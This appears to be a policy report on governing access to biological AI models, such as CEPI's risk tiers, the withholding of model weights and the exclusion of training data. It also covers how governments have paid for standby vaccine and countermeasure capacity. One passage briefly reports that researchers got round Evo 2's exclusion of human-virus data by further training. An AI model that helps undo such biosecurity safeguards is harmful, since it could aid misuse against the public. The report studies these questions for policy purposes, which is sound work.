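CEPI wrote these terms for vaccines, and they would need changes for a model. A replacement vaccine manufacturer needs the recipe, the starting materials and permission to use the patents, while a replacement host for a model needs the weights, the code, enough computing power and people who can run it. CEPI would also have to check that the new host could protect the weights, and the transfer that its access policy calls for could fail if the host could not. Choosing and vetting a backup host when the project starts would be safer.

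### A request from a small laboratory

Suppose a nine-person hospital laboratory finds an unfamiliar arenavirus in fourteen patients and posts its genome online. The staff want to know which parts of the virus's surface are least likely to change, so a vaccine developer can target them. The Engine has a suitable tool, but it can also show which changes would help the virus escape antibodies, so CEPI has placed it at level 4.

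The laboratory first asks to use the tool through an API. Its scientists have identity cards and can join a video call, but they use free email accounts and have published nothing. NTI would let the host accept a reasonable explanation where other evidence is missing, so the request could succeed if the reviewer uses that discretion. If the review takes five days, a foreign university that passed its checks last year could download the genome and get an answer the same afternoon. Even with everyone following the rules, the laboratory that discovered the virus would then be the last to learn how to fight it.

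The laboratory also asks for a copy of the model because its internet connection fails for hours at a time. Receiving a copy would require documents for a specific project, which the staff do not have because the outbreak began last week. They probably also have nowhere secure to keep the weights. CEPI should refuse the copy but have a regional hub run the analysis. The hub can return a ranking of the stable parts of the virus, which is what the vaccine developer needs, and withhold the list of mutations that defeat antibodies.

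CEPI cannot waive the checks in an emergency, because an impostor could send the same request. But it can carry out most of them beforehand. Health ministries could register their outbreak laboratories between outbreaks and name an official who can be reached at night. Some governments would leave out a laboratory in a region they distrust, so CEPI would also need another way for laboratories to register, perhaps through the regional office of the World Health Organization (WHO).

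CEPI and the WHO's African office discussed this problem in Nairobi in March 2026. Carter and Olsen report that participants wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context, but Carter and Olsen want clear, objective criteria set in advance. These aims conflict somewhat. A fixed list of documents is easy to apply fairly, but it favours institutions that produce a lot of paperwork. Giving reviewers discretion can help the nine-person laboratory, though it also allows them to favour their friends.

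### Refusing money until safeguards exist

A funder has the most influence before it pays. Applicants for CEPI's AI funding may have to complete a form, *AI tool risk identification* (2026), on which they describe their tool and rate from 1 to 4 how much it would help an expert cause harm, how far it would lower the barrier for a beginner, and how independently it operates. They also rate its benefits against its risks from 1 to 5, and must say whether the laboratory work is likely to produce a virus with enhanced epidemic or pandemic potential.

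CEPI can then reject the project, ask for more information, refer it to a higher level, accept it, or agree in principle but require extra oversight before it pays. It may also demand an outside evaluation or managed access. Applicants who want to make the tool fully open-source have to justify that choice, whereas many public funders expect researchers to justify keeping something back.

CEPI may pay for safety work that a project needs. Without that money, a rule requiring outside evaluation would favour large companies, because university groups rarely have the budget to hire people to attack their models.

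The scoring is flawed because the same model can get a lower average if its developer does no laboratory work. In the final table, a project scores 5 on the laboratory line if it involves such work and 1 if it does not. Suppose a model scores 4 for helping experts, 4 for helping beginners, 2 for autonomy and 2 for benefit against risk. Its average is 3.4 with laboratory work and 2.6 without, though a user could take the model's designs to any laboratory. CEPI does not say on the form how to combine the scores, so a careful reviewer can avoid the problem by judging each line separately. The applicant also supplies the scores and has an obvious reason to keep them low.

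CEPI reviews the model itself, which the US policy of July 2026 mostly does not. Developers who dislike CEPI's conditions can go to another funder, so its form will have more effect if other funders adopt something similar. NTI suggests that funders also provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow managed-access procedures, as an incentive.

### Keeping a model from general release

Once the public can download a model's weights, the funder cannot get them back. NTI would therefore allow fully open release only for tools at the lowest risk level. A developer can still publish parts of a riskier model, such as the code, which alone may be enough for a reviewer to assess the method. But a skilled team with enough computing power can recreate the model from its code and training data, so withholding just the weights works only while training remains expensive.

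Companies have tried several compromises. EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 protein model through an API and has released a smaller version openly for academic use. Microsoft worked with IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, to set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA-order screening. *Science* published the study, so readers can learn the findings without getting all the data and tools.

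A public funder could write either arrangement into a grant, but it would have to settle who pays after the grant ends. A research grant may last three years, and the developer might have to host the model, vet users and watch for misuse for another ten. A university department that runs out of money may be tempted to publish the files and close the service.

Under a 1985 presidential directive, if the US government wants to control the results of federally funded fundamental research, it normally does so by classifying them. Many American universities refuse grants that restrict publication, partly to keep their unclassified research free of other controls. An agency that wants a university to withhold model weights should therefore negotiate this before making the award, and let the researchers publish their methods and test results.

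### Restricting hazardous training data

Public databases already hold huge numbers of virus genomes. Anyone can get them from GenBank and its Japanese and European partners, while the influenza database GISAID requires users to provide an institutional email address and accept its terms. A funder would achieve very little by restricting another copy of these genomes.

A funder that pays for new experiments can decide in advance who receives the full results. For example, it might pay a laboratory to make 4,000 altered versions of a harmless stand-in for a virus's surface protein and measure how well each one avoids antibodies. The resulting table would show the effect of each change, which a list of genomes does not. NTI describes such data as a key bottleneck for biological AI, particularly in work on pathogens.

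A developer can also leave dangerous data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers got round this safeguard with further training, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the altered model had only a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

CEPI can't use this method for the Engine, because a vaccine platform has to learn about viruses that infect people. CEPI plans a federated system, in which data can stay with their owners while approved computations run on them. This protects the original records but not what a model learns from them, so CEPI will still have to guard any weights trained on sensitive results.

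### Proposals and their legal force

*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, says that safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary and that the United States has no comprehensive federal system to require secure storage of model weights, review before release or outside audits. It proposes a "private regulatory market", in which the government would define the safety results it wants and license technical auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards at the developers. It also proposes licensing sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers and a register of owners.

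Private auditors could hire specialists faster than a government agency can. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that fails too many models will lose customers, so the government would have to check the auditors' work and withdraw licences from lenient ones. The proposal also concentrates on frontier models, so a university's genome model might never be audited, even if it is better at designing viruses than any chatbot. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat general-purpose models, biological data and biological AI tools as separate subjects, which makes that gap easier to see.

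California's law on frontier models has the same gap, because it applies above 10²⁶ training operations. A common estimate multiplies six operations by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens. Evo 2's largest version has about 40 billion parameters and trained on roughly nine trillion DNA letters, each of which is a token:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴

Evo 2's training compute was about 2% of California's threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Evo 2 would have exceeded. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

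| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier-model law | State law | Developers of very large general-purpose models |
| US policy on high-risk life science, July 2026 | Federal policy, enforced through funding terms | Federally funded institutions; mostly exempts purely computational work |
| CEPI's access obligations | Contract terms | Each developer that signs them |
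| CEPI's AI risk form | Funder's procedure | Applicants and awardees whose projects include AI tools |
| NTI's four risk levels | Recommendation | Nobody, unless a funder or host adopts them |
| Belfer Center's licensed auditors | Recommendation | Nobody, unless the government sets up the system |
| Leaving virus data out of training | Voluntary practice | Developers that choose it |

For now, an official who wants to restrict a biological model has to do it mainly through the grant or contract.

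### Objections to restricting access

Many scientists object that restricting models is bad for science. Outside researchers find errors by examining a model, retraining it and testing it on problems its makers never considered. They can do only part of this through an API, and a host that dislikes criticism might deny critics access. NTI accepts peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access, and funders could go further by guaranteeing independent researchers access to the full model on a secure computer. That would answer most of the objection for the few tools at levels 3 and 4. Those tools would still lose the many small improvements that outsiders make to open software, and a funder should consider that loss when it assigns a risk level.

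Poorer countries have a separate complaint. Their scientists often supply the virus samples, but they may lack the publications, grants and institutional websites that a reviewer abroad expects. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird-flu samples with the WHO's network because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. A country that sends genomes to the Engine and then waits a week for permission to use it could reasonably stop sending them.

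NTI replies that an API can widen access, since a laboratory without a supercomputer gains little from downloading a model's weights. Free use through a nearby hub would help it more. That argument holds as long as the service stays open, but a government that depends on a foreign host can lose access over a political dispute. A downloaded model would keep working. CEPI could reduce that risk by giving countries that contribute data a share in governing the hubs and a contractual right to notice and appeal before it cuts off their access.

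The WHO's Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025, also favours sharing. Article 9.5, reproduced in a policy report by the non-profit drug developer DNDi (2026), concerns the access terms that governments attach to public research money. These may include licences for manufacturers in developing countries, affordable prices and access to technology. The article covers pandemic-related health products, and it is debatable whether a model that designs vaccines is one. A funder could meet the article's aims by sharing the vaccine and its manufacturing process widely while keeping the riskiest design tool under supervision.

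The strongest objection to these restrictions is that dangerous tools are already freely available. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools the surveyors examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of those they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. If an attacker can download one of these tools, requiring a long application form for a similar one mostly delays honest researchers.

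Restriction still makes sense for a model that can do something freely available models cannot, especially if its developers trained it on new experiments. It may also delay misuse while laboratory work remains difficult. In one trial, access to mid-2025 language models did not make 153 beginners significantly better at laboratory tasks related to building a virus. A 2026 study found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but it tested them on computer-based tasks, not laboratory work.

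A funder can test whether a restriction is still useful by running the restricted model and the best freely available one on the same problems, perhaps every six months. If the freely available model does as well, the funder should open the restricted model to everyone and spend the vetting money on something else.

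## How have governments paid for platforms that must be ready at short notice?

CEPI can decide who uses its vaccine tools, but it may still have no vaccine when an outbreak begins. Somebody has to maintain a factory, a trained staff and a usable product through the years when nobody needs them, and companies rarely do that at their own expense. Governments have tried at least six ways of paying for it, which differ mainly in who loses money if the product doesn't work and who loses it if no outbreak comes.

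The problem is hardest for a platform, a reusable method that a developer can quickly adapt to a new pathogen. A buyer can stockpile doses, but it has to pay for a platform before it knows which product it will want.

### The stockpile and payment on delivery

The most direct way to be ready is to buy the product and store it. The United States has done this since 1999 through what is now called the Strategic National Stockpile, which holds vaccines, antibiotics, antitoxins and protective equipment. The health secretary can release these supplies in an outbreak or after an attack. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must review the contents every year against current threats. Before buying a product, the secretary must also consider how much of it the country needs, whether it has a commercial market and when it will need replacing.

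For many of these products the stockpile is almost the only customer. In 2004 Congress passed the Project BioShield Act to persuade companies to develop them anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* explains that Congress set aside $5.593 billion for ten years and let the health department promise to buy a product up to eight years before expected delivery. At first the department could pay only when the company delivered a substantial part of the order. A company was therefore sure of a buyer if its vaccine succeeded, but had to absorb the cost if it failed.

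The first contract went badly. In November 2004 the department agreed to pay VaxGen, a biotechnology company that never had more than 120 staff, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, or $11.70 a dose. VaxGen was to deliver 25 million doses within two years, but it was still at least a year from finishing its mid-stage trial and had not finished testing whether the vaccine stayed stable in storage. *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, cites industry experts who called the timetable nearly impossible for any company.

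The two sides also had very different ideas of the odds. One health official put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a VaxGen official put it at 10% to 15%. Ignoring the cost of making the doses, and taking the middle of each range, the contract was worth:

0.85 × $877.5 million ≈ $746 million to the optimist

0.125 × $877.5 million ≈ $110 million to VaxGen

The FDA estimated at the time that a vaccine costs $500 million to $1.2 billion to develop. A company that believed VaxGen's odds could not sensibly have spent anything near that amount to win this contract. VaxGen signed anyway, counting on the department to be flexible about the deadlines.

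The department gave VaxGen two more years. But in November 2006 the FDA put the company's next trial on hold because it had not shown that the vaccine would stay stable, and on 19 December the department cancelled the contract. The confusion was only partly VaxGen's fault, because when the company signed, the FDA had not yet worked out what evidence it would want before allowing emergency use of such a vaccine. The government owed nothing for the doses VaxGen never delivered, but it had lost two years and still had no new vaccine.

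*HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (CIDRAP, 2006) reports that President Bush signed a law to revive BioShield on the day of the cancellation. A contract may now include an advance of up to 10% of its value, which the supplier repays if it fails to perform, and milestone payments of 5% each, which the supplier keeps. These early payments can total half of the contract's value. Under VaxGen's contract, the advance would have been about $88 million and each milestone payment about $44 million. Such payments would have moved part of the technical risk to the government, but they would not have made the vaccine stable.

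By May 2011 the department had committed about $2.56 billion to nine other products, including a treatment for botulism and an antiviral for smallpox. Once the government takes delivery, it bears the risk that the stock will expire before any attack or outbreak. GAO warned in 2007 that anthrax vaccine worth more than $100 million a year could expire unused. It suggested that the department share a single inventory with the Pentagon, which vaccinates soldiers and could use the oldest doses first. In 2007 the department ordered 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for $505 million. The vaccine also protects against mpox, but the department had let nearly all the doses expire by the time mpox spread in the United States in 2022.

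### Which threats BioShield may pay for

BioShield can normally fund only products against an agent that the Department of Homeland Security has designated a "material threat", meaning that it could harm enough Americans to affect national security. The health department must then decide that a countermeasure is necessary and, unless the product is already approved, find good evidence that it will qualify for approval within ten years. By 2007 there were assessments for 13 agents, including anthrax, smallpox, plague, Ebola and Marburg.

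BioShield can buy little from a company whose platform is designed to respond to unknown viruses, because an unknown virus cannot be on the list of threats. BARDA may still fund the company's development work. The law also covers products that the FDA has authorised for emergency use, but this helps only once a product exists.

Jacob Swett and Aman Patel, of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, want Congress to drop the rule. In rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, they call the list outdated and the process for adding to it sluggish. They also want the government to look beyond drugs to measures such as air filtration and better respirators, which would protect people before anyone had identified the pathogen.

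The rule lets suppliers see which threats the government takes seriously, and it stops officials from spending the whole fund on whatever disease is in the news. Congress could keep both advantages by reserving a fixed share of the fund for platforms and leaving the rest tied to the list.

### Paying for a standby factory

In the 2009 influenza pandemic, most of the US vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The government then tried paying for factories as well as doses. In 2012 the health department (HHS) picked three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing, run by Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, Novartis in North Carolina and the Texas A&M University System. ASPR (2012) put the government's share at about $400 million, of which Emergent was to get $163 million over eight years. The centres covered 35% of the construction costs, and HHS could renew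 the contracts for up to 25 years.

The centres were supposed to help smaller companies develop and manufacture countermeasures in ordinary years, and switch to making influenza vaccine in a pandemic. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014) reported nearly $440 million in awards over two years, including funding for a network of companies to fill vials, and found it was too soon to judge the results. The centres were not yet ready to respond quickly. According to CIDRAP, Novartis was due to prove its surge capacity in 2016, Texas A&M in 2017 and Emergent in 2020.

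The sites got little ordinary work. Before COVID-19, the department paid them to make small batches for other manufacturers, according to HSToday's summary of a later GAO audit. GAO found that underuse had kept the sites from fully developing their manufacturing capability, and that this affected COVID-19 vaccine production. A team that makes a few small batches a year gets little practice at running a large plant.

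In May 2020 the government awarded Emergent $628 million to support the manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines. The company had to keep its reserved capacity clean, staffed and ready to manufacture to legal standards. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca then signed separate agreements with Emergent, worth $482 million and $174 million respectively. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a congressional staff report for the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, lists the warnings the government already had. On 1 April 2020 BARDA's own reviewers had found "substantial evidence" that the plant was breaking manufacturing rules. They made three critical findings in a second audit that summer, but the government still added $30 million to the contract.

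Emergent made the two vaccines in one plant. In March 2021 it told the department that it had cross-contaminated millions of doses, and the government halted production until July. The FDA eventually released more than 180 million doses from before the halt. By August 2022, 525 million doses had been destroyed or marked for destruction, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022). Some of those had simply expired while the FDA held them in quarantine.

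Emergent received $330 million before the contract ended in November 2021. The government did not ask for it back, because the FDA had cleared some of the vaccine. Congressional staff say the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) terminated the contract because the company failed to follow manufacturing standards. In *Emergent and HHS Agree to End CIADM Arrangement*, the company says that it proposed leaving the programme and that both sides agreed. This seems to overstate how mutual the decision was, because HHS saved about $320 million by stopping payment.

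The government carried the risk that no outbreak would come, as expected when paying for a standby factory. It also bore much of the technical risk, because it had no reliable way to withhold payment when the plant was not ready. The contract made Emergent's duty to stay ready clear enough. A yearly full-scale practice run, with part of the fee depending on a usable batch, would have exposed the problem while it was still cheap to fix.

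Under current U.S. law, anyone who takes BARDA money to maintain manufacturing capacity must report every year on whether that capacity could support rapid production, and the health department must consult the FDA about whether the plant complies with the rules. These requirements only partly ensure readiness, because a company can still report favourably on a poor factory.

### Research against a 60-day deadline

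DARPA tried to speed up the work that comes before manufacturing. In 2017 it invited proposals for its Pandemic Prevention Platform, which aimed to deliver a countermeasure within 60 days of identifying a pathogen. According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, a team had to grow enough of a virus to work with, find potent antibodies against it, and deliver them so that animals had complete protection within three days. Ideally, a single dose would work in austere conditions and protect for more than 30 days.

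The programme was to last four years. Teams would spend most of the first three years building the platform and start demonstrating it at the end of the first. They could pick the viruses for the early demonstrations, but DARPA would choose the last two and not reveal them in advance, to imitate a real outbreak. Each team also had to run one early human safety trial and show that it could scale up production, potentially to 20,000 doses. DARPA encouraged ideas that were credible "even if risky" and did not require the teams to share the cost.

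AbCellera, a Canadian company that searches blood samples for useful antibodies, won an award worth up to $30 million in 2018. In late February 2020, while the programme was still running, it received blood from one of the first US patients to recover from COVID-19. Working with government scientists, it screened more than five million immune cells and found about 500 antibodies. The drug company Eli Lilly developed one of them, bamlanivimab, and gave it to the first trial patients about three months after the sample arrived.

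Bamlanivimab took three months to reach its first trial patient, longer than DARPA's 60-day goal, and it was then still far from protecting a population. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on 9 November 2020, more than eight months after AbCellera received the blood. It was also an intravenous infusion, which is hard to give in the austere conditions DARPA had in mind. Still, antibody drugs normally take years to reach emergency authorisation, and DARPA's investment was small compared with the government's first order for bamlanivimab, which cost $375 million for 300,000 doses. A Vanderbilt University team in the same programme found the antibodies that AstraZeneca developed into Evusheld, including the one that Livermore's researchers later redesigned.

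In April 2021 the FDA revoked the authorisation for using bamlanivimab on its own, because new variants of the virus resisted it. AbCellera's platform, whose first product was bamlanivimab, also helped to find a replacement, bebtelovimab. That is a good argument for funding platforms as well as individual drugs, although later Omicron subvariants resisted bebtelovimab too.

In this model DARPA pays even if the research fails, but once the money runs out, the developer bears the risk that no outbreak comes. DARPA expected teams to maintain their platforms for future threats after the programme, but did not explain in its call for proposals how it would enforce this. AbCellera could stay in practice because drug companies pay it to find antibodies for ordinary diseases. Canada had also promised it up to C$175.6 million in May 2020, partly to build a factory. A university laboratory with no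 commercial customers would probably have lost its team when the award ended.

### Buying before proof

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines, paid for doses before anyone knew whether they worked. The clearest example is Moderna, which BARDA promised up to $483 million for development in April 2020 and another $472 million in July. On 11 August, two weeks after Moderna's final trial began, the government agreed to pay up to $1.525 billion for 100 million doses, or $15.25 each. That brought the total to about $2.48 billion.

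Moderna could therefore manufacture its vaccine while still testing it. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, and deliveries started within days. If the trial had failed, the government would have lost most of its money. It did lose money on other candidates, including AstraZeneca's vaccine. It had committed up to $1.2 billion for 300 million doses, but the FDA never authorised that vaccine for use in the United States.

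Pfizer succeeded just as quickly on different terms. The government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after the FDA had authorised them and Pfizer had delivered them. VaxGen had accepted a similar arrangement in 2004. Pfizer could spend its own money while it waited, and its partner BioNTech had up to €375 million from the German government. Payment on delivery seems to work when the supplier is rich and the product is nearly ready. A small company with a promising platform usually needs the buyer to pay earlier.

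*Creating Advanced Market Commitments and Prizes for Pandemic Preparedness*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), favours a cheaper method for periods between emergencies. Under an advance market commitment, funders promise a subsidy on each dose if a company develops a vaccine that meets set requirements. The vaccine alliance Gavi launched one in 2007 for a pneumococcal vaccine, which reached poorer countries within about a year instead of the usual 10 to 15 years. However, several candidates were already in late-stage trials, so Gavi mainly sped up production. For vaccines at earlier stages, FAS suggests prizes for milestones such as protecting animals and completing a first human trial.

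According to the proposal, Warp Speed spent about $12 billion on vaccine development, and Congress probably would not spend so freely without a pandemic. That reluctance is the main weakness of preparing for outbreaks by buying vaccines before they are proven to work. In 2020 the outbreak had already come, so nobody had to decide who would pay for preparations if there were no outbreak. Moderna's order required it to deliver doses but not to keep a factory ready for the next virus.

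### Reserving capacity in Europe

The European Union and the United Kingdom addressed that problem after the pandemic. In June 2023 HERA signed agreements under the EU FAB programme with Pfizer, CureVac, the Spanish company Hipra and Bilthoven Biologicals in the Netherlands. The agreements reserve enough capacity to make 325 million doses a year in an emergency, across three types of vaccine. This costs the EU at most about €160 million a year, or roughly €0.49 per dose of annual capacity. The EU would pay separately for any vaccine it needed.

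EU FAB suppliers must keep their production lines, staff and materials ready, and give the EU priority when it declares an emergency. They can use the plants for other products in the meantime, which avoids the idleness that harmed the American centres. A supplier that cannot produce has broken its agreement. EU FAB reserves factories but does not pay for vaccine design, so the EU still needs a vaccine that works. No emergency has yet tested the arrangement.

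A buyer may pay for readiness because expanding production in an emergency is slow. Emergent BioSolutions' *Bridging the Gap* (2026) estimates that a manufacturer tripling its output needs 8 to 12 months to hire people and up to two years to train them fully. Vials and filters can take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and companies that fill vials are typically booked a year ahead. Emergent based these figures on its own experience, and it has a reason to make a surge sound slow because it sells to stockpiles. Its record in Baltimore does support the point about staff, since many workers there were new to the industry. The company argues that governments need stockpiles to cover the months before a factory catches up, and notes that EU FAB suits pandemic vaccines better than antitoxins or vaccines for the most dangerous agents.

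In December 2022 the UK signed a ten-year agreement with a single supplier, Moderna, which built a research and manufacturing centre at Harwell in Oxfordshire and promised to spend more than £1 billion on research in the UK. The centre opened in September 2025. It can make up to 100 million doses in a normal year and up to 250 million in a pandemic, and the UK has priority in an emergency. The government committed to buying Moderna's vaccines for respiratory diseases over the term but has not published the price.

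Regular orders keep the Harwell staff in practice, so the government does not have to pay them to wait. In return, the government bears much of the risk that demand will fall. In autumn 2025, with seven years left on the agreement, it limited free COVID-19 vaccination mostly to people aged 75 and over and those with weak immune systems. The UK has also committed itself to one company's mRNA technology, whereas the EU has reserved more than one type of vaccine plant. Harwell will be of limited use if a protein vaccine works better against a future virus.

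### A fixed annual fee for antibiotics

Hospitals try not to use new antibiotics because bacteria become resistant to drugs that doctors use often. This benefits patients but can bankrupt the developer, whose income depends on sales. Achaogen, an American company that BARDA had supported, went bankrupt in April 2019, less than a year after the FDA approved its antibiotic plazomicin.

The National Health Service in England has tried paying for access to drugs instead of the volume used. In July 2022 it began paying fixed fees for two antibiotics, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam. Each company gets up to £10 million a year, however much of its drug doctors prescribe. The contracts run for three years at first and can last up to ten, so the two could cost £200 million in total. In 2024 the government extended the model to the whole UK, with fees of £5 million to £20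 million a year depending on the drug's value to the health service.

The companies must keep the drugs in supply and support careful prescribing. Both drugs were already licensed when the fee began, so the companies had carried all the technical risk by then. The health service carries the risk that hardly anyone will need the drugs. A subscription therefore suits a product that already works, but does little to help a company that is still developing one.

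The British scheme has achieved its most direct aim of separating the companies' income from the number of packs they sell. It is much harder to tell whether the scheme has led anyone to develop a new antibiotic, because England is a small part of the world market and a company that starts research now may not have a drug until the late 2030s.

### Maintaining products that are not finished

The six models leave a gap between research and a licensed product. A drug may pass its first safety trial and then sit in a freezer because nobody will pay for the next trial. In 2026 the Pentagon awarded a contract to maintain such unfinished countermeasures under Rapid Access to Products in Development (RAPID).

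Officials can use an unlicensed product in an emergency if the disease is serious, it is reasonable to think the product may work, the benefits outweigh the risks and there is no adequate alternative. They can do so quickly only if someone has maintained the product by testing stored batches for decay, updating the safety file and making sure that a factory can still make it. This work costs a small developer money and brings in no revenue.

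Maintaining unfinished drugs costs far less than finishing them all, and it gives the Pentagon something to try against a threat that nobody ranked highly enough to fund in full. But many of these products would fail in later trials, and maintaining them won't show which ones. The Pentagon therefore risks maintaining a product that doesn't work, as well as one it never needs. Products that decay in storage, as VaxGen's vaccine did, are also poor candidates for keeping in reserve.

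### When the buyer changes its mind

Suppliers can meet all these duties and still lose their contracts. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled awards to Moderna worth $766 million for pandemic influenza vaccines, including one against H5 bird flu. Moderna published good early results the same day. In August the department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, though it let a few late-stage contracts finish.

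Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that the money should go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. A buyer may drop a technology it thinks will fail, but Kennedy applied the wrong test for preparedness. After the virus changed, COVID-19 vaccines stopped far fewer infections but still prevented severe illness and death. The main advantage of mRNA in a pandemic is that companies can redesign and manufacture the vaccine quickly, and the department offered no replacement that was as fast.

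After the cancellations, CEPI agreed in December 2025 to provide up to $54.3 million for a final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. In return, Moderna promised to set aside 20% of its production for poorer countries in a pandemic. CEPI's funding is a small fraction of what Moderna lost, and it is now less clear who has first claim on American-funded capacity.

The US government had been an unreliable buyer before. Congress set BioShield's money aside for ten years so that companies could count on it, but had removed $1.461 billion, more than a quarter, by 2011. Much of that went to BARDA for developing countermeasures, a reasonable use but not the one Congress had promised suppliers. The health department left the standby factories short of work for years. Standard federal contracts also let the government terminate for its own convenience. It then pays for work done and the costs of stopping,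 but not the profit the supplier expected to make later.

A supplier deciding whether to keep a platform ready has to allow for all this. It can ask for more money at the start, insist on a cancellation fee, or look for a second buyer. Each of these makes readiness more expensive for the government, even when officials intend to keep their word.

| Model and main case | Who bears technical failure | Who bears the risk of no outbreak | What the supplier must do to stay ready | Result |
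|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on delivery: BioShield and VaxGen, $877.5 million | Supplier; since 2006 the government can share it through milestone payments | Government, once it has the doses | Deliver on time; upkeep only if the contract includes storage or spare capacity | No VaxGen vaccine; other products bought, some of which expired |
| Standby factory: Emergent, $163 million from 2012 and $628 million in 2020 | Mostly government in practice | Government | Keep plant, equipment and staff fit to manufacture | 525 million doses condemned; more than 180 million released |
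| Research on a deadline: DARPA and AbCellera, up to $30 million | DARPA | Developer, after the award ends | Maintain the platform, with no stated enforcement | Antibody in patients in about three months; resistant variants by 2021 |
| Purchase before proof: Warp Speed and Moderna, about $2.48 billion | Mostly government | Did not arise, because the outbreak had begun | Deliver the doses; no lasting duty | Authorised vaccine in December 2020 |
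| Reserved capacity: EU FAB, up to about €160 million a year | Supplier if it cannot produce; EU if no vaccine design works | EU | Keep lines, staff and materials ready, and give the EU priority | Not yet tested |
| Reserved capacity with regular orders: UK and Moderna, ten years, price unpublished | Shared | Mostly UK government | Run the Harwell plant and be able to expand output | Plant opened in 2025; no pandemic yet |
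| Fixed annual fee: UK antibiotics, up to £10 million a year each | Company, before licensing | Health service | Keep the drug in supply and support careful use | Stable income for two drugs; effect on new research unclear |
| Maintenance of unfinished products: RAPID, 2026 | Pentagon | Pentagon | Keep batches, records and manufacturing methods usable | Too early to judge |

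## Can frontier AI be stockpiled, reserved or requisitioned for an outbreak?

A government can store a copy of a frontier model, pay for reserved access to one, or use emergency law to order a supplier to serve it first. Reserved access looks the most useful. A stored copy soon falls behind newer models. A priority order cannot create more processors, and it may not be enough to compel a developer to remove its model's safeguards. The US law behind such orders, the Defense Production Act, expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again.

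The vaccine precedents apply only partly to frontier AI, because developers already run their models all day for paying customers. A government has to pay for the assurance that its scientists can log in during an outbreak, ask about pathogens and get enough computing time. It doesn't have to keep an idle workforce in practice, which the US government failed to do at Emergent's vaccine plant in Baltimore.

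| Payment model | Equivalent for frontier AI | Where it holds | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment on delivery | Buy a copy of the weights once it passes a test | The developer bears the cost of a model that fails | The copy falls behind, and the developer may refuse to hand over its best weights |
| Standby factory | Build a public data centre for outbreaks | The processors can do other research in quiet years | Chips age, and the centre still needs a current model |
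| Research on a deadline | Pay teams to adapt a model to an undisclosed pathogen in a set time | It tests the skill that an outbreak demands | Nobody pays the team to stay together afterwards |
| Purchase before proof | Fund a model before anyone knows whether it will work | It suits biological models with no commercial market | General models have a market, so public money changes little |
| Reserved capacity | Pay for priority access to a hosted model and computing | The supplier can sell the capacity to others who accept interruption | Safeguards or a suspension can still block the buyer |
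| Fixed annual fee | Pay the same sum however much the agency uses the model | The developer's income doesn't depend on outbreaks | The product changes during the contract, unlike a licensed antibiotic |
| Maintenance of unfinished products | Pay the developer to keep an old model running | The agency keeps a version it has tested | The old model occupies processors that newer ones could use |

DARPA's method of funding research against a deadline is easy to apply to AI. A funder can give several teams an unfamiliar viral genome and time their work on it, at little cost and without handling a live virus. Paying for a product before it is proven to work, as Operation Warp Speed did, makes less sense for a general-purpose model. Moderna needed public money to manufacture doses before its trial ended, whereas frontier developers build new models for the commercial market anyway. Advance payment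 makes more sense for a specialised model of arenavirus proteins, since hardly anyone would pay for it between outbreaks.

### How quickly a stored copy falls behind

A model's weights don't spoil in storage as VaxGen's anthrax vaccine did. An agency can keep copies in two buildings and use a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that nothing has changed. The equipment needed to run the model ages faster. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, list dependence on specialised processors among the ways AI differs from conventional software, because speed and cost can vary greatly between types of hardware. The agency would therefore also have to store the software that runs the model, and regularly start the model on the machines it expects to have in an outbreak.

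The bigger problem is progress elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a model frozen for two years would trail the best available one by:

14 × 2 = 28 points

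Epoch scored GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The agency with the two-year-old copy would therefore be slightly further behind than someone still using GPT-4 when GPT-5 came out. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, putting GPT-5 17 points behind after 13 months, which is consistent with the estimate.

The index measures general ability, and nobody can convert its points into days saved in an outbreak. A higher score also does not necessarily mean that a model is better at biology. For example, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 rarely beat a simple, free method at designing DNA sequences.

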